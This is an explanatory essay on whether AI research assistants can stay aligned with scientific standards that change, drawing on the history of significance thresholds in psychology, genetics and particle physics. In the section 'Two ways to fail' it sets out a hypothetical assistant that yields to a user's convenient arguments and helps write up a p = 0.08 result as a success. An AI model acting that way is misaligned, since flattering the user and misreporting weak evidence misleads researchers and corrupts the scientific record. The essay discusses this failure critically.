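# Can AI research assistants stay aligned with scientific communities whose standards change?

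## What would it mean for an AI research assistant to share a scientific community's standards?

An AI research assistant is an AI system that does research tasks such as searching the literature, analysing data, and drafting or reviewing papers, and it sometimes runs a whole study. It learns what research looks like largely from published work, which met the standards of its time. Those standards can change. Psychologists, for example, now distrust study designs that their own journals published for decades. In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to act on the goals and values of the people it serves, which is harder when a field keeps revising its values. When a field's standards of evidence change, does the assistant change too, and should it?

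### What the assistants do

*Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) places AI research systems on a scale from single-task assistants to machine scientists that work mostly on their own.

Literature search is one of the more modest tasks for an AI research assistant. Elicit, a commercial tool, takes a question in plain language and returns a report with citations. According to its product page, *AI for research & decision-making*, Elicit searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of evidence on such tools, reports that Elicit returns fewer irrelevant papers than the searches behind finished evidence reviews but misses more of the relevant ones, and that its results have varied when people repeated a search.

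Workbenches go further and cover many stages of a project. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app that reads papers, runs analyses, draws figures and edits manuscripts, while a separate reviewer agent looks for wrong citations and numbers with no traceable source. (An agent is a model that uses tools to take a series of actions, rather than only answering as a plain chatbot does.) Anthropic reports that a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute has used the app to produce about ten long review articles, each of a kind that used to take his team up to two years.

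The most autonomous AI research assistants carry out complete studies. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which picks an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three manuscripts the system had written to a 2025 workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and one of the three manuscripts scored above the acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew it, as planned, because they did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating such work. By September 2026, *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) had reported a system whose papers received higher average ratings than human-written ones, though the reviewers were also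 AI. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes similar work outside computing, in a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology where an AI system proposes experiments on yeast, evaluates the outcomes and refines its hypotheses.

Scientists' everyday use of AI assistants is more modest. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up about a third of the Claude sessions and nearly half of those in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 academic scientists on ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When scientists asked for help carrying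 out research, they followed up on the output after about one request in three. They no doubt checked some of the rest without telling the chatbot. Still, if a scientist doesn't comment on the assistant's choice of method, that choice has a good chance of ending up in the study.

Most of these researchers use general-purpose models rather than tools built for their field. Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in March 2026, and general-purpose models made up 75.9% of all the tools respondents mentioned, according to the publisher's press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). A psychologist and a geologist may well be asking the same model what counts as enough data.

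### Aims, methods and conventions

An evaluative standard is a rule, threshold or value that a scientific community uses to judge whether work is good enough to accept. These standards vary widely in kind and change at different speeds, so it helps to sort them into layers.

Some research aims at prediction and some at understanding, and an AI system can achieve the first without the second. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold but doesn't show why they fold that way. A community that cared only about prediction might consider the work finished, but Thais and colleagues think the folding still has to be explained.

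Methods are ways of working that serve the aims. A medical researcher, for example, randomises, giving patients the drug or a placebo by chance, so that any differences between the two groups before treatment are due to luck. Researchers also check one another's work through replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding recurs, and reproduction, which means rerunning the analysis on the original data to check the reported numbers. A finding can be reproduced but not replicated if the calculations were correct and the original sample was unusual by chance.

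Conventions settle details that the aims and methods leave open. The best-known example is the threshold for statistical significance. A field picks a threshold, very often 5%, and lets researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value falls below it. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and the other assumptions of the statistical model held. (It is not the probability that there is no effect, a misreading common even among scientists.) No natural fact determines the 5% level, and statisticians have argued over it for decades. With the same amount of data, a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed effects. Thais and colleagues point out that which error matters more depends on a community's values, resources and interests.

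The borders between the layers are not sharp, but the order is useful. People who want to change a convention usually argue from the layers above it. They might say, for example, that a threshold lets through too many findings that fail to replicate, and that the community wants findings that are true. Someone who wants to change the aims has much less to argue from. So an assistant that treated the 5% threshold as firmly as randomisation would misunderstand the community it works for, and treating randomisation as a matter of taste would be a worse mistake.

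### Twenty people per group

Suppose a psychologist asks an assistant to plan an experiment on whether a short writing exercise reduces anxiety, with 20 people doing the exercise and 20 in a comparison group. Groups of that size were common in psychology for a long time. Suppose also that the exercise really lowers anxiety scores by half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a "medium" effect. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.

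How likely is the study to find it? Statistical power is the probability that a study will give a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Here it takes a few lines to work out. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two group averages varies by chance from one run of the study to the next, with a typical error of

√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32.

To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference has to be about twice that error, or 0.64. The true difference is only 0.5, so the power is about 34%, and about two out of three such studies would miss the effect. Any study that did find a significant benefit would overstate it by more than a quarter, because the observed difference would have to be at least 0.64. Raising the power to 80% takes 64 people per group.

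The right answer to the psychologist depends on what the assistant is meant to be aligned with. One candidate is common practice, meaning what most published work in a field does, regardless of official guidance. If that is the target, an assistant trained on decades of psychology papers could reasonably approve the plan.

A field's stated standard is the one set by its journals, societies or guidelines. Under the American Psychological Association's reporting standards, authors should explain how they arrived at their sample size, and the usual benchmark is the 80% power that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed. If a researcher expecting a medium effect planned to test 20 people per group, an assistant following this standard would object and suggest 64, or ask why the researcher expects a medium effect.

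The reflective standard is what the community would adopt after examining the evidence and arguments about its own methods. On reflection, psychologists might decide that 64 is also too few, because researchers guess their effect sizes from a literature that overstates many of them. Or they might prefer to measure each person before and after the exercise, which can detect an effect with fewer people, or to pool participants across several laboratories. No document contains this standard, so an assistant aiming at it has to argue for what the community would conclude, and that argument can be wrong. The danger is that the assistant will present its own preferences as the field's considered view.

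This leaves out the psychologist, who may have money for 40 participants and a thesis due in June. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we have to ask whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", because it makes little sense to ask whether it is aligned in the abstract. A research assistant might be aligned with the user, the journal, the field's current standards or the standards the field would like to have, and here each calls for a different number of participants.

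### How a language model gets its habits

Nearly all of these assistants run on large language models. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as statistical systems that predict sequences of tokens (words, symbols or fragments of text) from patterns in extremely large datasets. In the first stage of making one, called pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next token in an enormous body of text that includes scientific papers.

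That yields a model that imitates text well but is not yet a good assistant. So developers collect human judgements, typically by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. People cannot rate millions of answers, so the developers train a reward model to predict their judgements, then use its scores to train the language model further. Both stages can pass on a view of what good research looks like, from the papers in pretraining and from the raters through the reward model.

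A model's training data stop at a cutoff date, so they don't include guidelines that journals issue later. Retrieval partly makes up for this by searching a database or the web when a question comes in and giving the model the results along with the question. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey AI tools across the whole course of a research project and find them strongest on tasks with this kind of grounding and fragile on tasks that call for scientific judgement. Retrieval can supply the new guideline, but the model still has to give it more weight than thousands of older papers that did things differently.

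Yamada and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence about how much the training cutoff matters in practice. They built an automated reviewer and asked it to predict which papers a machine-learning conference had accepted. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. It scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, which its training data might have included, and 66% on papers from 2025, after the cutoff. The margins of error overlap, and human reviewers also scored 66% in a comparable exercise. This is mildly reassuring, but a conference has little time to change its criteria in one year, and a field that has just reversed itself would be a harder case.

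### The proposal for "scientific alignment"

The position paper by Thais and colleagues is the fullest attempt so far to say what an assistant should be aligned with in science. They argue that general alignment, which aims to make models helpful, harmless and honest, does not guarantee good science, and that without explicit scientific goals developers will optimise for whatever they can measure. Their examples include GNoME, a system that predicted many stable crystal structures that materials scientists described as largely impossible to synthesise, and research agents whose designers use conference acceptance as a stand-in for scientific value.

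In place of such proxies they propose five norms:

- *Traceability*: a chain of inference connects each claim to evidence and prior knowledge.
- *Coherence*: outputs fit with established knowledge, or openly flag where they conflict with it.
- *Verifiability*: people can check the outputs against nature and against earlier results.
- *Calibration*: the system represents its uncertainty accurately.
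- *Intelligibility*: scientists can question the output, reason with it and see where it stops applying.

They use the term "technical alignment" for building these norms into the design, training and evaluation of models. They suggest doing this with a "scientific constitution", a written list of principles that a model learns to use when evaluating and revising its own answers, or by rewarding sound reasoning steps as well as correct conclusions. Systemic alignment concerns the institutions around the model, including peer review, credit, funding and the training of young scientists. They argue that each kind of alignment needs the other, because well-designed tools can still erode the institutions that use them, and governance rules alone don't specify what a developer should build.

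Most scientists would probably accept the five norms, but an assistant could satisfy most of them and still endorse the psychologist's plan. It could propose 20 people per group, justify the number by citing hundreds of earlier studies that used it, present the proposal in a form that anyone could check, and remain fully coherent with the literature. Only calibration clearly counts against the plan, because so small a study leaves wide uncertainty, and calibration doesn't set a limit on how much uncertainty is acceptable. Thais and colleagues accept that fields must fill in such details. They say that the norms are universal but their working definitions vary. In chemistry, verifiability means repeating the experiment, while in astronomy, where nobody can rerun a supernova, it means finding independent lines of evidence that agree. But a field that reforms its methods rewrites exactly those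 working definitions. Coherence is also a poor test of a plan if a bad standard produced much of the established knowledge, and the duty to flag conflicts helps only if the model weighs the dissenting evidence fairly.

In their defence, the norms sit close to the level of aims, where change is slow, and a written constitution is easier to inspect and amend than preferences buried in training data. They also want scientists to deliberate about these values together, and they call for the "continual evolution of the epistemology of science". But they set out no procedure for revising the list or a field's reading of it. They don't say who may propose a change, what evidence would justify it, or how long an assistant should keep applying the old version while the change is debated. The open problems they list for a scientific constitution are conflicts between principles, translating abstract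 norms into specific fields, and telling better reasoning from surface compliance, but a constitution could do well on all of these and still be out of date.

### Two ways to fail

An assistant can follow an outdated standard. For example, it might advise a psychologist to use 20 participants per group because many past studies did. The psychologist then runs another study of that size, and the result joins the scientific record. The problem may go unnoticed because a well-read colleague would have given the same advice some years ago.

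An assistant can also abandon a sound standard too readily. Suppose the psychologist comes back with a p-value of 0.08 and tells the assistant that significance thresholds are arbitrary and that many statisticians want to get rid of them. Both statements are true, but they are also very convenient for someone whose result has just missed the threshold. If the assistant agrees and helps write up the finding as a success, it has discarded the rule in the kind of case the rule is meant for. A serious reformer might make the same argument, but she would have made it before seeing the data and would have applied it to results she disliked.

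If developers train a model to hold firm when users push back, it will also resist users who are right about a reform it has not caught up with. But if they train it to update quickly on new arguments, users can more easily talk it out of good practice, and a motivated researcher can usually find a recent paper to cite.

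## How have statistical thresholds been set, defended and changed?

The psychologist with the p-value of 0.08 had a point, because nobody derived psychology's 5% threshold from anything. Geneticists and particle physicists use far stricter thresholds and have better arguments for them. A geneticist needs a p-value below 1 in 20 million to report a link between a common genetic variant and a disease, and a particle physicist needs about 1 in 3.5 million to announce a new particle. When their thresholds proved inadequate, geneticists replaced theirs within a few years, while psychologists have kept 5% through decades of criticism and changed their other practices instead.

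### Where the 5% level came from

Before researchers reported p-values, they measured chance variation in probable errors. Half of all chance results fall within one probable error of the average, a distance of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. By the early twentieth century, many researchers took a difference of three probable errors, or about 2.02 standard deviations, as a sign of more than chance. Chance produces a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so these researchers were working close to the 5% level before anyone recommended it.

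The English statistician Ronald Fisher made the 5% threshold explicit in his 1925 handbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. He noted that a result falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its expected value by chance one time in twenty, and he called this a convenient limit for judging significance. A year later, in an article on field experiments, he told readers who found one in twenty too lenient that they could use one in fifty or one in a hundred. He preferred 5% and ignored results that fell short of it. But he would accept a scientific fact as established only if a properly designed experiment "rarely fails to give this level of ...", so in his view a single p-value below 0.05 was mainly a reason to repeat the experiment.

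Fisher later turned against fixed significance levels. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) quotes his remark that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for every year and every circumstance.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a rival to Fisher's theory in 1933. Fisher tested a single hypothesis, usually that there was no effect, and treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence against it. Neyman and Pearson wanted the researcher to also name an alternative and to set, before seeing any data, acceptable rates of false alarms (alpha) and of missed real effects (beta). Power is one minus beta, so the calculation that led to 64 people per group comes from their theory. The right alpha depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital that screens donated blood for a virus can accept many false alarms, because throwing away good blood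 does much less harm than infecting a patient.

Most psychology students learned neither theory. They learned what Gigerenzer (2004), in *Mindless statistics*, calls the "null ritual". The researcher sets up a hypothesis of no effect without specifying an alternative, rejects it at the 5% level, accepts her own hypothesis, and does the same in every study. Fisher came to object to the fixed level, and Neyman and Pearson would have objected to the missing alternative. According to Gigerenzer, textbook writers usually presented the procedure as statistics itself, without naming Fisher, Neyman or Pearson or mentioning their disagreement. In *Statistical Rituals* (2018), Gigerenzer adds that the ritual removes judgement where statistical theories require it.

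In *Gigerenzer at the PSA* (2016), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo questions part of this history. She points out that each school has several methods and rival interpretations, and she questions the common picture of Neyman and Pearson as quality-control theorists with nothing to offer on inference. Her objections concern how to describe the founders, and Gigerenzer's account of the textbooks doesn't depend on that. A student or a language model could read many of those textbooks without learning that the 5% threshold began as one man's preference.

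### The statisticians' statement

In March 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA), the professional body for statisticians in the United States, took the unprecedented step of issuing a statement about the use of p-values. Mayo (2026), in *Comments on “The ASA p-value statement 10 years on”*, lists its six principles. In paraphrase:

- A p-value can indicate how badly the data fit a specified statistical model.
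- It does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
- Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value crosses a threshold.
- Sound inference requires researchers to report everything they did.
- A p-value does not measure how large or important an effect is.
- Taken alone, it is not a good measure of the evidence about a hypothesis.

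Mayo attended the meeting that led to the statement and doesn't regard it as especially radical, though it drew criticism from all sides. One practical weakness was that its principles were mostly about what researchers should not do, and researchers with data to analyse need to know what to do instead. Over the next three years, statisticians and scientists proposed several incompatible alternatives.

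### Would 0.005 be better?

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.005, but only for claims of new discoveries. Results between the two thresholds would count as "suggestive", and journals could still publish them.

Their main argument is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 false, so that there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. At the 5% level, 50 of the 1,000 false hypotheses also come out significant. That makes 130 significant results, and 50 of them, or 38%, are false. At 0.005 there are only 5 false alarms, and 5 out of 85 significant results, or 6%, are false. In general, if researchers test R true hypotheses for every false one, the share of significant results that are false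 is

α / (α + power × R),

where α is the threshold. A researcher who takes "p < 0.05" to mean a 5% chance of being wrong would, in this example, be out by a factor of more than seven.

Keeping the power at 80% under the stricter threshold takes about 70% more participants, so the psychologist studying the writing exercise would need about 109 people per group instead of 64. The table applies the same assumptions to several versions of that study, in which any real effect is half a standard deviation.

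| People per group | Threshold | Real effects found, of 100 | False alarms, of 1,000 | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 34 | 50 | 60% |
| 64 | 0.05 | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 64 | 0.005 | 49 | 5 | 9% |
| 109 | 0.005 | 80 | 5 | 6% |

Larger samples help at either threshold, but at 0.05, 50 out of 150 significant results would be false even with perfect power. A laboratory that adopts 0.005 without recruiting more participants gets most of the improvement in reliability but misses half of the real effects.

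The table's figures depend on there being one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. If half of the hypotheses psychologists test were true, only 6% of significant results would be false at the old threshold. The figures also depend on researchers planning one analysis and reporting it whatever the result. In practice, some researchers try several analyses and report those that cross the threshold, which is called p-hacking. If p-hacking got 2% of false hypotheses past the 0.005 threshold, rather than the nominal 0.5%, 20% of significant results would be false at the table's one-to-ten ratio.

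Benjamin and his co-authors based a second argument on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, and multiplying it by the odds before the study gives the odds afterwards. They calculated that a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 3.4 in favour of a real effect, under what they considered reasonable assumptions. If the odds start at one to ten, even a factor of 3.4 leaves them at about three to one against the effect. A p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor between 14 and 26, which from the same starting odds would make a real effect more likely than not.

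*Redefine Statistical Significance Part XVI*, a blog post on the dispute, counts 72 researchers behind the proposal and 88 behind the reply by Lakens and colleagues. Lakens and colleagues agree that a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. But the estimate of one in ten came from a model of publication bias in 73 psychology studies, and they ask whether it is supposed to describe all of science, one discipline, or one researcher's ideas. The range of Bayes factors also depends on which hypotheses one compares, and they see no reason why one arbitrary scale should match another.

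They also reanalysed the evidence from a large replication project. Of the original findings with p-values below 0.005, 49% were significant again when replicated, against 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. The difference between the two rates has a p-value of 0.015, which counts as only suggestive under the proposal. The difference seems to favour a lower threshold, but it might not last if the threshold changed, because p-hacked results tend to cluster just below 0.05 and might then cluster just below 0.005.

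The practical objections seem to me the stronger ones in a field with fixed budgets.

Larger original studies leave less time and money for replications. They also encourage researchers to study people who are easy to recruit, such as students and online volunteers, rather than patients with rare conditions. Lakens and colleagues would drop the label "statistically significant" and have researchers choose and justify an alpha for each study before collecting data. This is close to what Neyman and Pearson intended. But reviewers would have the difficult job of judging whether a justification is sound or merely convenient, and most journals receive a study only once it is finished.

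### Should researchers drop the threshold?

In 2019 *The American Statistician*, an ASA journal, published a special issue of 43 papers on life after "p < 0.05". Its three editors, including the ASA's executive director, Ronald Wasserstein, went further than the 2016 statement. Their advice on the term "statistically significant" was "don't say it and don't use it". They said researchers could still calculate p-values but should report them as continuous quantities, treating 0.049 and 0.051 as practically the same. They also opposed sorting results into three or more categories, which ruled out the label "suggestive".

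They were writing as individuals, but many readers took the editorial for official policy. Karen Kafadar, then the ASA's president, appointed a task force to clear up the confusion, and it published a statement in 2021. Mayo quotes its conclusion that p-values and significance tests, "properly applied and interpreted, are important tools that should not be abandoned". An assistant that looked up the ASA's view would therefore find a policy statement with six cautions, an editorial by the association's executive director against the whole vocabulary of statistical significance, and a task force statement defending the tests, and it might have to work out which of these represents the association's position.

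Mayo thinks the task force was right. She argues that nobody has tested a claim if no outcome would count against it, and that a researcher who has given up all thresholds can't say that an effect failed to replicate. The special issue's editors could reply that scientists can compare two estimates and their uncertainties without sorting them into successes and failures. That works well enough while scientists are only describing results, but a drug regulator has to decide whether to approve a drug, and a laboratory has to decide whether to build on a finding. Those decisions require some cut-off, and it is better to choose it before seeing the data.

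Mayo was replying to a ten-year review of the controversy that Robert Matthews wrote for the magazine *Significance*. One of Matthews's objections is that calculating a p-value assumes the result is a fluke, so the p-value can't also be used to decide whether it is one. Mayo answers that every proof by contradiction assumes what it sets out to refute. She is right that the assumption is harmless in itself. But a small p-value, unlike a contradiction, is not conclusive, and the 38% in the example above shows how much can depend on what else one knows about the hypothesis.

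By the time of the review in March 2026, the 2016 statement had more than 8,000 citations and 850,000 views. Leading medical journals had been moving from bare p-values towards confidence intervals, which give a range of effect sizes compatible with the data, and some cited the statement in support of their policies. The proposal to move the threshold to 0.005 was by far the most cited of the recent proposals for fixing the problem, but no authority had imposed it, and 0.05 remained the usual threshold. The review concluded that the change had been gradual rather than radical.

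### What psychologists changed instead

The p-values reported in psychology have changed while the significance threshold has stayed at 0.05. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, extracted p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024 and measured the share of each article's significant results that were "fragile", with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. This share fell from 32% in the years up to 2011 to about 26% in 2024, and it fell in every branch of psychology.

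If every study tested a real effect with 80% power, 26% of the significant results would be expected to be fragile. If every study had the 34% power of the plan with 20 people per group, more than half would be fragile. Samples grew over the same period. Bogdan reports in *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, that the median social psychology study went from 80–100 participants to about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50% to 100% larger than a decade ago.

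The 26% figure doesn't show that the average study now has 80% power. The average article contains about 17 p-values, and some come from checks that were almost certain to succeed. Online recruitment has also made large surveys cheap, so part of the improvement may come from psychologists choosing questions that are easier to answer. Bogdan found that researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to report the weakest p-values, and that their preference for expensive, laborious and subtle topics explains about two-thirds of the link between rank and weaker p-values. Few people would want psychologists to stop studying infants or depressed patients because those studies produce weaker p-values.

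Still, common practice improved a good deal while the official threshold stayed at 5%. An assistant that knew only the threshold would miss this improvement.

### Candidate genes

Geneticists' reform was faster and more drastic. In the 1990s and early 2000s, reading DNA was expensive, so researchers looking for the genetic causes of a disease usually picked a gene that seemed likely to matter. For depression, an obvious candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that common antidepressants act on. Researchers compared how often patients and healthy people carried each variant of the gene, often in samples of a few hundred, and applied the usual 5% significance level.

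The method produced many papers. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) reports that a 2013 literature search on genetic association and the disorder returned more than 1,500 hits. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with one another. They had pooled the available studies for 26 of the genes, and seven of these were significant at the 5% level.

The false-positive formula helps explain the problem. Suppose that, for every variant with a detectable effect on depression, researchers test a thousand that have none. Even with 80% power, 98% of the results significant at the 5% level would be false. The real studies had much less power, because the true effects turned out to be tiny. *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* (Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon, 2019) describes what later work found for schizophrenia. Thousands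 of variants probably contribute to the risk, and the strongest common one raises the odds of the disorder by about a third. Only about 1% of the associated variants lie in protein-coding DNA, where researchers had expected to find them.

Those later studies didn't require anyone to guess. A genome-wide association study compares variants across the whole genome between people with and without a disease, and in the mid-2000s new chips made this affordable. But a researcher who tests a million variants at the 5% level should expect 50,000 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole study at about 5%, geneticists divide 0.05 by the number of independent tests. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so several million variants amount to only about a million independent tests, and

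0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Benjamin and his co-authors cited the genetics threshold as a precedent for their own. Lakens and colleagues reply that genetics never gave up 5%, since the false-positive rate for a whole study is still 5%. Their arithmetic is right, but geneticists changed their practice by counting every test, which psychologists who try six analyses and report one have not been doing.

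Larger studies soon supported the new threshold. Duncan and colleagues follow the strongest common association with schizophrenia through three rounds of data. In 2009, with about 7,000 people, its p-value was 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, just under the threshold. It fell to 2.2 × 10⁻¹² in 2011, with about 52,000 people, and to 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ in 2014, with about 150,000. The p-value of a real effect should fall like this as samples grow. Results from candidate-gene studies, by contrast, had become less clear as more studies came in.

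In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 genes that had each been studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They recorded their analysis plan in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes did. There was also no clear evidence that the genes mattered in combination with childhood abuse or poverty. Duncan, who published one of the earlier candidate-gene studies in 2009, now writes that the newer findings should entirely supersede it.

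A few candidates for substance use did point to the right gene. Researchers were also roughly right about a dopamine receptor gene in schizophrenia, though they had studied the wrong variant.

### Keeping the genetic threshold up to date

Journals and consortia turned the calculation into a rule. *Guidelines for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues, 2012) set out the policy of the journal *PLoS Genetics*. Most studies aimed at discovering genes had to report a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, ideally with an independent replication, because avoiding false positives matters more in gene discovery than avoiding false negatives. Studies of how genes work together were expected to control both kinds of error. The journal also expected researchers to share their data unless they had compelling reasons not to. Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues described these as guidelines rather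 than dogma, and noted that genome-wide association studies had gone from extraordinary to commonplace in five years.

Because this threshold was calculated, geneticists can check whether it still holds. Cheruiyot, Yang and McRae (2025), in *GWAS significance thresholds in large cohorts of European ancestry*, checked it using genetic data from 348,501 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They generated 1,000 artificial traits with no genetic cause, scanned the genome for each trait, and recorded the smallest p-value from each scan. The right threshold is the value that the smallest p-value falls below by chance in only 5% of these scans.

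For common variants, those found in more than 5% of the population's copies of the relevant stretch of DNA, the threshold came out at 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, almost exactly the old figure. But modern studies also include rare variants, which add independent tests. When the analysis included variants as rare as 0.1%, 22% of the scans produced at least one false positive at the old threshold, and about 30% did when the trait had a lopsided distribution. Cheruiyot and colleagues therefore recommend 5 × 10⁻⁹ for such studies.

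They also found that, for real traits, around a fifth of the associations that passed the old threshold failed a stricter one. They call these associations false, which goes too far, because a real but weak association can also fail a strict test. They acknowledge that the new threshold could miss some true discoveries, and that it applies only to people of European ancestry, since patterns of inheritance differ between populations. Even so, this is an unusually clear example of a standard that researchers can update, because the 5% goal stays fixed and the threshold changes with what researchers test. An assistant that had learned the reason for the threshold could work out when it no longer applies.

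### Five sigma

Before claiming a discovery, particle physicists want an excess of at least five standard deviations, or five sigma, over what known processes would produce. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, gives the equivalent p-value as 3 × 10⁻⁷ and notes that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything weaker.

*Shifting Standards*, Franklin's 2013 history of particle physics experiments, traces the five sigma rule from the early 1960s, when physicists had no such standard, through three and four sigma to five. *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics* (Staley, 2013) draws on Franklin's work and describes five sigma as a recent convention rather than a formal requirement.

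The five-sigma figure had been around for longer. In the 1960s physicists looked for new particles as bumps in their graphs, and in 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld surveyed the claims. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), he estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. If each was a separate opportunity for a random fluctuation to look like a particle, about 135 a year would reach three sigma, about three a year would reach four, and one would reach five about every 35 years. Rosenfeld also warned that "a little enthusiasm" in the analysis, a practice now called p-hacking, could turn a fluctuation of two or three sigma into one of four or five.

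Like the geneticists, physicists argue that the more places researchers look, the stricter they have to be. Geneticists can count their tests, but physicists could only guess how many graphs their colleagues had examined, so five sigma includes a generous margin for that uncertainty. Experience supports some caution. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a signal that appeared in both of the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, at 3.9 sigma in one and 3.4 in the other, but disappeared when more data came in.

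*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that an error physicists haven't allowed for can produce a false discovery at any level of significance. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, at about six sigma, and the team later traced the result largely to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. The five-sigma threshold is still useful because it rules out luck, so physicists can concentrate on looking for mistakes.

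Some physicists think their colleagues now apply the five-sigma rule without remembering what it was for. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, writes of a "mythology" of five sigma. He objects that using a single level for every claim conflicts with the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. A particle that theory predicts at a known mass should need less support than one that would overturn a century of physics. Physicists can turn a sensible rule into a ritual, as psychologists have, but the physicists' ritual does less harm because they still publish weaker results, without calling them discoveries.

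### Why genetics moved faster than psychology

The most obvious difference between genetics and psychology is technology. Genotyping chips gave geneticists a method that made the old one unnecessary and led to more discoveries and fewer mistakes. A young geneticist could build a career on the stricter standard. Psychologists had no comparable invention, so for most of them a stricter threshold meant doing the same kind of study with more participants and getting fewer publishable results.

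The failure of the old method was also easier to see in genetics than in psychology. A genome-wide study covers the candidate genes along with everything else, so researchers could see in the same data that new associations had appeared and the old ones were missing. When a psychology experiment fails to replicate, its defenders can attribute the failure, sometimes correctly, to the translation, the use of student volunteers or the decade in which the study was run.

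Researchers' need to share data and equipment also helps a field enforce a threshold. No single laboratory could recruit 150,000 people for a schizophrenia study, so psychiatric geneticists pooled their samples in consortia, and anyone who wanted access had to follow the consortium's rules. A handful of journals also expect 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a geneticist who preferred 5% had few other places to get data or publish. Particle physicists are in a similar position because they work in enormous collaborations and share very few accelerators. A psychologist, however, can run a study with 40 students and send it to any of several hundred journals, and the ASA has no authority over those journals.

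The quality of the argument probably mattered too. Geneticists could roughly agree on how many independent tests a genome contains, and they could calculate the threshold by dividing by that number. The case for 0.005 depends on how many of psychologists' hypotheses are true, which nobody knows. It is hard to say how much each of these explanations matters, because they all predict the same outcome and there are only three fields to compare. But none of them depends on geneticists being more open to criticism than psychologists.

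Genetics also appears to have changed faster if one counts only geneticists. Psychiatrists and other researchers outside the consortia kept studying candidate genes, and Border and colleagues observed in 2019 that interest in them remained strong. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covered studies published between July 2012 and March 2019, the month the refutation appeared online. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) reviews candidate-gene studies on whether particular variants change the effect of exercise, though it warns that a large, dependable effect from any single common variant is statistically unlikely.

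The original papers also remain in the literature, because journals don't normally retract an honest study when a larger one contradicts it. A reader who opens a candidate-gene paper from 2005 may find no sign on the page that geneticists no longer believe it. An assistant that went by the number of papers on each side would probably conclude that the serotonin transporter gene affects depression.

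## What did the replication reforms change about what counts as good evidence?

Psychologists kept the 5% threshold, but they give less weight to a p-value below it than they used to. Twenty years ago, a reviewer who read that a writing exercise had reduced anxiety, with p = 0.03, would mostly have asked whether the effect was interesting and the experiment well designed. A reviewer today may also ask when the researchers chose their analysis, what else they tried, and where the data are. Psychologists, and many economists and political scientists, now judge the procedure that produced a result as well as the result.

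This makes statistical sense because a p-value is valid only if the researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, and a reader can't tell from the number whether they would have. Two papers can therefore report p = 0.03 from the same number of people, and one can be much better evidence than the other.

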